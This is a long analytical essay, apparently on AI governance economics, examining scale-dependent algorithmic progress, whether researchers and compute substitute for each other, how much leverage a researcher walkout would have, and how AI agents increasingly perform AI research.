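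Most components gave gains of less than a factor of two. The largest of these gains, 1.87, came from changing where the network rescales its internal numbers to keep them stable. A better optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights during training, gave 1.67. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. Different learning rate schedules made little difference.

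The gains also didn't multiply. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from adopting the Transformer, gives a total of 21.7-fold, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer directly with the older kind of network, the gain was only 7.9-fold. In a narrower test, they returned four components to their 2017 versions at once. The expected gain from modernising them, based on the separate results, was 3.55-fold, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. They attribute the gap to how the parts of a design suit each other. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping old parts into a modern design one at a time makes each newer part look more important than it was. The value of a researcher's new method to a lab therefore depends on what the lab already uses.

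Gundlach and colleagues then included rough figures from other studies for what they could not test well: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (networks that use only some of their weights for each word), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. These brought the total to a factor of about 76 and left a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Two changes that grew with scale

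The explanation they propose is that their models were too small to show most of the gain. Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time and carry a running memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes and fitted the same kind of curve to each family:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

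L is the loss and C is the training compute. The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because language is partly unpredictable. The exponent α measures how quickly the remaining loss falls as compute grows, and was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The effect of this small difference compounds as compute grows. An LSTM needs (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067), or about 99 times as much compute, to reduce the removable loss from 3.4 to 2.5, while a Transformer needs about 27 times as much. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of 99/27, or 3.7, over that reduction. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the advantage at 7.9 times at the higher loss and 29 times at the lower one. At the amounts of compute that labs used in 2017, the curves imply an advantage of about 77 times, not far from the 60 that Ho and colleagues attribute to the switch from LSTMs to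 Transformers.

The other scale-dependent change corrected a 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan, which advised labs to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model and relatively little on more data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model named Chinchilla that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's recipe was nearly right for the small models in the 2020 experiments but became more wasteful as models grew. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the correction took so long because the mistake mattered little until training runs were huge, and because finding it took a series of very expensive runs.

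Gundlach and colleagues extended both curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They compared the gains on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they count | 2.6 times | 12% |
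| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total. A 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 is about 2.1-fold a year. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain, which is 6.5 times as large. Better data, better tokenizers and many small inventions might explain the difference, as might errors in the curves.

For anyone training at 10^16 operations, the algorithmic gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold. At the pace of Moore's law, hardware would have improved 32-fold in a decade. So the usual claim that algorithms have improved much faster than chips may be true only for large labs.

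### Progress against which baseline?

Scale dependence also means that correct measurements of algorithmic progress can differ depending on the baseline. Suppose a lab trains the same design, a Transformer with a mixture of experts, with more compute every year and changes nothing else. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, measured against an LSTM, the lab's algorithms would appear to improve by about 63 percent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each new scale. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the design's advantage would stay at 2 times, so progress would be zero.

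Because of this reference dependence, we can't neatly divide AI progress into a share from compute and a share from ideas. If we measure from an old baseline, we credit algorithms with gains that labs got by scaling up. But without the Transformer, the same chips would have achieved far less. Some of the growth needs both inputs, so it can't be assigned to either one alone.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme formula. Let capability equal min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With A at 10 and T at 100, capability is 1,000. Raising A to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also rises. The real relationship is presumably less stark, but the formula shows how researchers could keep improving algorithms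 without any benefit until their lab gets more compute.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The weakest step in this argument is the long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of up to 29 million weights, and ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics chips that were several generations old. Anson Ho of Epoch AI objected that an earlier version of the paper extrapolated from runs of at most 10^18 operations to 10^23. The current version stops at about 10^22, which is still about 10,000 times the largest run.

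Over that distance, small errors in the exponents become large errors in the total. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents, 0.026, by a quarter in each direction. If they keep the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed and change only the slope beyond it, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. If they instead fix the other constant in the curve, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million, though that also shifts the curve away from the losses they measured. Their abstract at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, gives a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure. The share of progress due to the two scale-dependent changes has stayed much steadier, at close to 90 percent.

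The exponents could also be wrong because researchers have spent years learning how to train Transformers well at every size, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. With better settings, an LSTM might scale better than theirs did, which would shrink the gap. But other researchers have found that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech too, so the whole effect is less likely to be an accident of one setup.

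The study also includes no experiments on data and none on reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since 2024. Ho notes that capabilities rose during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, argues that reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too. A model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds, so a model that is too weak has nothing to learn from. Several studies have also found that small models stop improving at a lower level than large ones. But nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute, and doing so would be hard because reinforcement learning comes after so many other choices about data and training.

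Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that labs may have found methods that work well at scale because they were scaling up and so had reason to look for them. If compute had been scarce, researchers might have put the same effort into getting more from small runs, as university groups already do to some extent. In that case, ideas depended on compute in the past because of what labs chose to look for, and the dependence might weaken under a long compute shortage or a government cap on training runs.

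One of their figures fits this reading. They estimate that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. GPT-2 is much larger than anything in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments but tiny next to a current model, so this looks like fast progress at a modest, fixed scale. But training time also falls when engineers make better use of the same chips, a gain that doesn't show up in a count of operations.

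### Mixture-of-experts models

Newer work on mixture-of-experts models is a better test, because it uses larger runs and a method that labs now rely on. These models contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each word to a few of them, so a model can hold far more weights than it uses for any one word. Gundlach and colleagues counted this method as a constant gain of 2.

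In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models to compare mixture-of-experts designs with ordinary "dense" networks, which use all their weights for every word. The advantage of mixture-of-experts rose steadily with compute. From runs of up to 3 × 10^20 operations, they predicted that a good design would be more than 7 times as efficient as a dense network at 10^22. To test this, they trained a model that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion weights for each word. It slightly outperformed a dense model of 6.1 billion weights trained on the same trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, with about a seventh of the computation.

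If the gain at 2023 compute was 7 instead of 2, Gundlach and colleagues' total would rise from 3,360 to nearly 12,000. This assumes that the gains multiply, which their own ablations give reason to doubt. The size of the effect is also very uncertain, and Forethought cites another estimate of a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 operations. According to *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law, not the exponents. If so, the advantage should eventually level off.

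The evidence is clearer for small models. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) did more than 2,000 training runs. With 10 or 20 million weights active at a time, no mixture-of-experts configuration beat the dense models. From 50 million upwards, even badly chosen configurations often did. The researchers suspected that total training compute mattered more than model size, so they gave the 10-million models 20 times more data and the 20-million models 5 times more. The results then resembled those of the 50-million models, which had a similar compute budget.

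A researcher limited to the smallest of these runs would have concluded that mixture-of-experts was a bad idea. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods may look useless or even harmful until someone tries them at scale.

### What it costs to find an idea

If good ideas prove better only in large runs, researchers need a lot of compute to discover them as well as to use them. Barnett (2025), of MIRI, tested this on the historical record in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta or DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the models these built on. For each, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model for the original paper, including those trained only for comparison, and recorded how powerful the hardware was.

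Most of these ideas took little compute. Half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips. The Transformer itself took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips, and its advantage over LSTMs was already large at that scale.

Some ideas take a lot of hardware but very few operations to develop. Nine of the 36 produce mathematically the same result as the old method, only faster or with less memory. A short test is enough to confirm that they work, but it may have to run on a big cluster. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training data and weights over many chips, took almost no operations to develop but nearly 600 times as much hardware as the Transformer.

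Researchers are also using more compute per innovation. Leaving out the nine, operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year and hardware capacity by about 2.1, both faster than the price of computing fell. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take about 10^24 operations and a cluster equivalent to 1,000 H100s.

Barnett's method undercounts compute in several ways. Papers rarely report failed experiments. Barnett counted only the paper that introduced each idea, but a lab may spend far more compute confirming that the idea still works in a large model. The list also leaves out post-training and unpublished work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. However, the researchers would probably have been more careful if they had had less compute, so they probably used more than the minimum they needed.

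Barnett's figures are easier to reconcile with the mixture-of-experts results if we separate the resources needed to find an idea from those needed to establish its value. A small team can often develop a method and show that it works in a small model. Finding out whether it is worth using in a frontier training run takes much more compute, and until someone does that, the team can't prove that its idea is worth much.

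### Data as a third input

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count better data together with better methods, but researchers separated the two in an experiment published in September 2026. They took one openly published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2's recipe. They then trained models on combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

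At the largest scale, six years of better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and six years of better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Together they improved it about 15-fold, or by a factor of 1.57 a year, rather than the 44-fold product of the two, because the gains overlapped, as they did in the ablations of the Transformer.

The experiment probably understates the importance of model recipes. Many changes to model design since 2019 were meant to keep very large runs stable or to fit long texts into memory, and models this small have neither problem. The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, code and court opinions, did worse than an older set of ordinary web pages on these English-language questions, but might have done better on other tests. The experiment also left out post-training and any data that labs create or buy.

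Data filtering may matter less as models grow. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models of different sizes on a sample of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept about 2 percent of the text. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million weights, given enough training, did best on the unfiltered sample. Some large models also gained from extra documents whose words had been shuffled, perhaps because a model can still learn which words tend to appear together.

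Data filtering, by contrast, helps less as compute grows. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text could become better than filtered text at about 10^30 operations. That is about 2,000 times the largest known training run, so people who are good at filtering data will stay useful for a while. But the estimate rests on small samples that the models read many times.

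Other kinds of data are harder to replace with compute. Labs pay doctors, scientists and programmers to write questions and worked answers, and pay companies to build simulated workplaces where models can practise. According to Epoch AI, the revenue of Surge AI, which sells such material, had passed $1 billion by August 2025. Its competitor Scale AI was probably a similar size before Meta bought a large stake in it. Customers would be unlikely to pay this much for material they could easily do without.

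Data suppliers and data engineers are therefore a third group with something to withhold, alongside researchers and compute holders. A supplier could refuse to sell to a lab, or sell only on conditions. A lab's data engineers could leave, taking with them knowledge that labs rarely publish about which mixtures of text work. But a lab can hire another supplier or recruit experts directly, so any one supplier has limited leverage unless its material is unusually good. Suppliers also have no obvious reason to want more safety than their customers do, since they earn more when labs train more.

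Labs can also get some of their data by distillation, in which a stronger "teacher" model produces data for training another model. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with about 3 percent of the training compute, but someone first has to train the teacher. A lab with plenty of compute can make its own synthetic data, while a smaller lab may have to rely on a competitor's model.

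### Who gains from a scale-dependent idea

Large labs gain more from any efficiency improvement because they spend more, and the gap widens when the improvement is larger at greater scale. Suppose a small lab spends $10 million on a training run and a large one spends $1 billion. If a new method makes compute 3 times as effective for both, the small lab gets a run that would have cost it $30 million, a benefit of $20 million, while the large lab's benefit is $2 billion. If the factor is 3 for the small lab but 10 for the large one, the large lab's benefit rises to $9 billion, 450 times the small lab's. These figures are upper limits on the method's value, because neither lab would necessarily have paid for the extra compute.

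When most of a method's benefit appears only in large runs, a researcher has few places to take it. A startup may offer more freedom, but it can't get most of that benefit or afford a salary that reflects it. The researcher's real alternatives are the few other labs with enough chips, or a cloud company willing to supply them, so the researcher's bargaining power depends on several such labs competing for staff.

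Scale may also make individual researchers easier for a lab to replace. Forethought argues that bigger runs make good ideas more obvious. If nobody had invented the Transformer, even a clumsy version would look impressive at 2026 budgets because it would far outperform an LSTM. On this view, researchers with a lot of compute need less judgment to spot a promising method, and a lab that loses an inventor could expect someone else to make the same discovery before long.

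One reason to doubt this is that a lab can't afford to run every unimpressive small experiment at full scale, so somebody still has to decide which ones to try. People who have watched methods succeed and fail in very large runs probably choose better, and they can only have gained that experience inside a lab that does such runs. If so, people who have ideas have less leverage than the smaller number who know which ideas keep working at scale.

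Compute holders also need ideas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a company still training LSTMs in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times more chips to keep up. But Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla correction in 2022. These two ideas account for most of the measured gain, and because they are public, their inventors can't withhold them from anyone who can afford to use them.

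The advantage of large labs may not be permanent. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models competition between developers with large and small compute budgets. In the model, better exponents give bigger developers a growing multiplier, but smaller ones still catch up in the long run as long as some progress keeps reaching the whole field. That could take a long time, and a researcher in a dispute with an employer has to compare the offers available now. Someone who leaves a frontier lab over safety for a place with a thousandth of the chips loses much of the value of their own ideas as well as the salary.

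## Whether researchers and compute can replace each other

How much losing researchers or chips hurts a lab depends on how well it can substitute one for the other. A lab with too few researchers can run more experiments and keep whatever works, while a lab with too few chips can have its researchers choose experiments more carefully. The elasticity of substitution measures how well such swaps work, and estimates of it for AI research range from about zero to more than 2.5.

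### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if a producer can easily use more of one to make up for less of the other. For example, a landowner can dig a ditch with ten people and shovels or with one person and an excavator. Inputs are complements if each is of little use without the other. Vans and drivers are complements at a delivery company, because another van adds nothing until somebody can drive it.

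Economists often describe both cases with the constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research output, K is experiment compute and L is researchers' labour. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab could produce something with only one of them. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and output is zero if either is missing. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the Cobb-Douglas form. At σ = 0 the lab must use the two in fixed proportion, and whichever is scarcer relative to that proportion determines output.

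The elasticity also describes how a firm responds to prices. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. A lab that wants the same output at the lowest cost will buy about six times as much compute per researcher if σ is 2.58, twice as much if it is 1, and the same amount as before if it is 0. Economists can therefore estimate σ from how labs' compute per researcher changed with relative prices.

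### Two estimates from the same purchases

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, did this for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, chip prices from cloud rental rates, and pay from company accounts where possible and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites.

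Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. But the baseline treats an operation as equally useful whatever the size of the lab's models. If researchers can tell whether a method works only by testing it at scale, they need bigger experiments as models grow. So in an alternative version, they replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is its experiment compute divided by its training compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that a lab needs researchers and near-frontier experiments in fixed proportion.

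The versions give different results because, relative to researchers' pay, operations became much cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Labs bought so many more operations that pay shrank as a share of total spending, as happens when firms can replace labour with a cheaper input. Experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than operations got cheaper. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which they would not have done if they could easily have used people instead.

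Whitfill and Wu see a case for each version. The baseline has better data. But if the baseline were right, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

The data on experiment compute are the weakest part of the study. Labs don't publish the figure, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. If the true ratio was constant, using the wrong value would not affect the baseline. The experiments version has a deeper problem because the ratio is its key input. Fixing it at a third implies that every lab could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so the data contain no variation in the variable whose effect the regression should measure. Whitfill and Wu say in a footnote that the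 estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the fit looks almost perfect.

The ratio is probably wrong as well. The spending figures that Denain and Wu collected for MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI imply that labs spend three to nine times as much on experiments and other research as on final training runs. If that multiple grew as compute got cheaper, labs moved towards compute faster than the data show, so the baseline estimate is too low.

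Whitfill and Wu also estimated σ in other ways. DeepMind's data alone, which include the best pay figures, give 2.30 for the baseline and about zero for the experiments version. Using only data from 2020 onward lowers the baseline to 1.49. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89, slightly below 1, which would make the inputs weak complements. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the baseline estimates fall on both sides of 1, and a lab can do without one of its inputs only if σ is above 1.

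### What a walkout would cost

Suppose compute and researchers have equal weight, and 90 percent of a lab's researchers leave while it keeps all its chips. If σ is 2.58, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is 0.61. The remaining tenth of the researchers contribute 0.1^0.61, or 0.24, compared with 1 for compute. The average of the two is 0.62, and raising it to the power 1.63 gives 0.46, so research output falls by 54 percent.

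The table shows the same calculation for walkouts of other sizes and for other elasticities. The elasticity of 0.83 is the bottom of the range that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives as most likely for AI research.

| Elasticity | 10% leave | Half leave | 90% leave | All leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | −5% | −27% | −54% | −68% |
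| 1 | −5% | −29% | −68% | −100% |
| 0.83 | −5% | −30% | −72% | −100% |
| 0 (fixed proportion) | −10% | −50% | −90% | −100% |

The elasticity σ hardly matters for small walkouts, unless researchers and compute must be used in fixed proportion. Losing a tenth of the staff cuts research output by about 5 percent whether σ is 0.83 or 2.58. The dispute over σ matters mainly if nearly everyone leaves. The last column is also a reason not to take 2.58 literally, since at that value a lab with no researchers would keep about a third of its output, even though nobody would be there to choose the experiments.

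Some of the damage would take a while to show, because a lab that stops finding new methods keeps the ones it has and can still train larger models. If better algorithms account for half the growth in effective compute, a 54 percent fall in research output would slow the lab's overall progress by about 27 percent.

The calculation also treats all researchers as interchangeable. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone were as good as the top employee instead of the median one. If they are even roughly right, a walkout by a few of the best researchers could slow progress more than the departure of many average ones.

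Estimates of σ are usually higher over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones suggests this is because firms gradually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A lab that has just lost its staff can't redesign its research immediately, so a walkout does the most damage in its first months. Whitfill and Wu's estimates reflect how labs adjusted over years, so they may understate the harm of a sudden walkout.

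If the lab kept its staff and lost 90 percent of its experiment compute, output would fall by the same percentages, because the two inputs have equal weight. But labs spend far more on chips than on pay, which is a reason to give compute more weight. With three quarters of the weight on compute, a 90 percent walkout cuts output by 29 percent at an elasticity of 2.58 and by 49 percent at 0.83. Losing 90 percent of the compute cuts output by about 74 and 84 percent, respectively.

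If researchers and compute are complements, a united group on either side has something close to a veto, because more of the other input can't make up for what the group withholds. If they are substitutes, the side that is easier to replace loses most of its bargaining power, and with the weights above, that side is the researchers.

### Does compute limit the pace of progress?

Most of the work on this elasticity comes from a debate about whether AI could rapidly improve itself. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve the algorithms they run on, the better systems make further improvements, and progress accelerates without any new chips. Researchers at Epoch AI objected that experiments need compute, so a shortage of chips would eventually limit the benefit of extra thinking. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used the economists Oberfield and Raval's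 estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They concluded that an acceleration driven by software alone would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Forethought considers a case where compute is fixed, compute and labour have equal weight, and the number of researchers grows without limit. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, progress can speed up by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

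| Elasticity | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Small differences in σ just below 1 matter a great deal, and no existing dataset could measure it that precisely. Forethought argues that the low ceilings are implausible, since trillions of brilliant researchers would surely find ways to speed up progress more than sixfold with today's chips. They could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and tune every layer of the software. Forethought therefore expects σ to lie between 0.83 and 1, an intuition drawn partly from conversations with AI researchers. A sceptic could accept the low ceiling, and Forethought concedes that this view is worth exploring.

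Forethought's argument that the formula fails at extremes is stronger. Economists estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold. Predictions about an intelligence explosion apply it to ratios thousands or millions of times higher, where nobody has tested it. In principle, enough AI systems could work through a neural network's arithmetic themselves and simulate an experiment without running it, so at the limit thinking can replace compute entirely. The manufacturing data also cover increases in the number of workers but not in their intelligence or speed, and a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment.

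The two sides also disagree about which input is fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so a lab could do more thinking and more experiments without buying hardware. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. Most of the innovations on Barnett's list needed far less compute than the largest runs of their day, which fits this answer.

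Whitfill and Wu model the pace of algorithmic progress as θ × A^φ × F^λ, where A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the combined input of researchers and compute, θ is a constant, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If φ is above 1, each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. If researchers and compute are complements and the supply of chips is fixed, an explosion requires φ to be above 1. But human researchers alone could then set one off, which Whitfill and Wu think is unlikely. If researchers and compute are substitutes, φ + λ only has to exceed 1, which Epoch AI considered possible in earlier work.

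After weighing these arguments in 2025, Forethought gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. It also expected limited compute to slow an intelligence explosion mainly in its later stages. The early stages matter more for someone bargaining with a lab, and in those stages elasticities of substitution between 0.83 and 1 give similar results.

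### How much research AI already does

When Forethought wrote, AI systems that could do research were mostly hypothetical, but by the autumn of 2026 they were doing part of the job. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though they had more compute as well.

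OpenAI published a second report under the same title in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

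Uneven progress across tasks limits how much automation can help. Kwa makes this point about faster coding at Anthropic. If the rest of a researcher's job is a strict bottleneck and originally took half their time, even instant coding would only double their output.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that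 METR found most informative.

To double overall progress, AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates the required speedup with the Cobb-Douglas formula. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Part of a lab's progress comes from larger training runs, so algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double the total. With equal weights, research output is the square root of the product of compute and labour, so with compute fixed, labour must rise four to nine times. Because easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, Cotra guesses that the current figure is about 10. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

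These figures also allow a rough check on the estimates of σ. Under the production function, a 12-fold rise in labour, with experiment compute growing as before, would raise research output 5.3 times at an elasticity of 2.58, 3.5 times at 1 and 3 times at 0.83. At zero, output would not rise at all. A speed-up of two to three times is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of zero, unless experiment compute also grew faster. It is also below the 5.3 times predicted at 2.58, but crowding could explain that, since the prediction falls to 2.3 times with λ at 0.5. People are also poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, so the 12 may be too high.

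### Research judgment

The ability to choose good experiments is arguably what makes researchers hardest to replace. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this ability separately from coding. In each of eight research tasks, the model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code on a single chip, with 40 hours of chip time in total. Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 human experts to do the same job under the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

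The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the experts (interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Frontier models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration.

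Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as a multiplier on experiment compute, so doubling a researcher's taste is equivalent to doubling their experiment compute. On that definition, good judgment replaces compute. Longer thinking may also replace it. When they made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became 1.38 times as efficient and the total cost rose 53 percent, though the uncertainty interval for the efficiency gain includes no gain.

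The test favours the models in several ways. The tasks have fast, clean scores, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tried became about half as efficient. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. No human submission, and none of the 540 model submissions, contained a component that was new to the literature, so the test gives little information about who is better at inventing things.

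It also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to measure something close to this with a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. They estimate that human researchers agree with the benchmark's preferred answers only 77 percent of the time. When experts disagree this often, it's hard to prove either that a model can replace them or that it can't.

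### Who gains when the researchers are software

Whitfill and Wu's model includes AI researchers with one more equation:

L = H + (A × K_run) / c

H is human labour, K_run is the compute a lab uses to run AI researchers, and c is the compute each one needs, before counting gains from better algorithms (A). Because part of the labour now comes from chips, a party that cuts off a lab's chips removes its AI researchers as well as its experiments.

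In the equation, AI researchers work on their own and add to the human total. Cotra instead pictures them making each human researcher ten times as fast. Both pictures can describe the same lab on an ordinary day, but they lead to opposite conclusions about a walkout. The table shows the loss of research output if AI has raised a lab's research labour tenfold, the two inputs have equal weight, and agents do proportionally less work when they have fewer chips.

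| Elasticity | 90% of staff leave, agents can work alone | 90% of staff leave, agents need staff | Lab loses 90% of its chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | −7% | −78% | −83% |
| 0.83 | −4% | −64% | −87% |
| 0 (fixed proportion) | 0% | 0% | −90% |

If agents can work alone, researchers lose nearly all their leverage at every elasticity. If agents need staff, each person who leaves takes the work of ten with them, and a walkout does serious damage unless the inputs must be used in fixed proportions. In the bottom row, the lab has far more labour than its chips can use, so it could lose most of that labour with little effect. Controlling a complementary input gives someone a veto only while that input is scarce. In the chip column, the loss is at least 83 percent at every elasticity.

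In late 2026 labs were closer to the middle column. OpenAI reports that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that high-level planning was a minimal part of agents' work. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described signs that it could soon. For now, staff who direct agents may have more leverage than researchers had before, while staff whose work agents already do well may have less.

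This probably won't last. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finish alone doubled in seven months, and spending on agents is rising much faster. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. Total coding-agent use at OpenAI has recently been doubling about every month, according to Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

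Much of the influence that staff lose goes to their own executives, who decide how a lab divides its chips between experiments, agents and customers. Compute can move easily between uses, as it did at OpenAI in August 2026. After early evidence that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, the company confined work on it to more secure environments. In the following week, the chips assigned to training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, so the total hardly changed and the restriction did little to slow the lab as a whole.

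Outside suppliers gain too, though they still can't reliably check how much compute goes to safety research. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

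## How fast ideas spread between labs

A lab that loses a researcher may keep the researcher's ideas, because several labs can use the same idea at once. When an engineer who knows how to keep a large training run stable moves to a rival, the old employer still has the code, and both labs now know the technique. A third lab may also work it out independently. A researcher can therefore withhold an idea only until others have it. A chip supplier can keep a customer short of chips for as long as it chooses, because a chip in one company's data center can't also run in another's.

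### How ideas leave a lab

Ideas spread fastest through publication, which reaches everyone at once. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction spread this way. Ideas still pass from small labs to large ones. The Chinese lab DeepSeek has published a memory-saving network design and a reinforcement learning method, and Anson Ho notes in an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI that the biggest labs still follow the academic literature.

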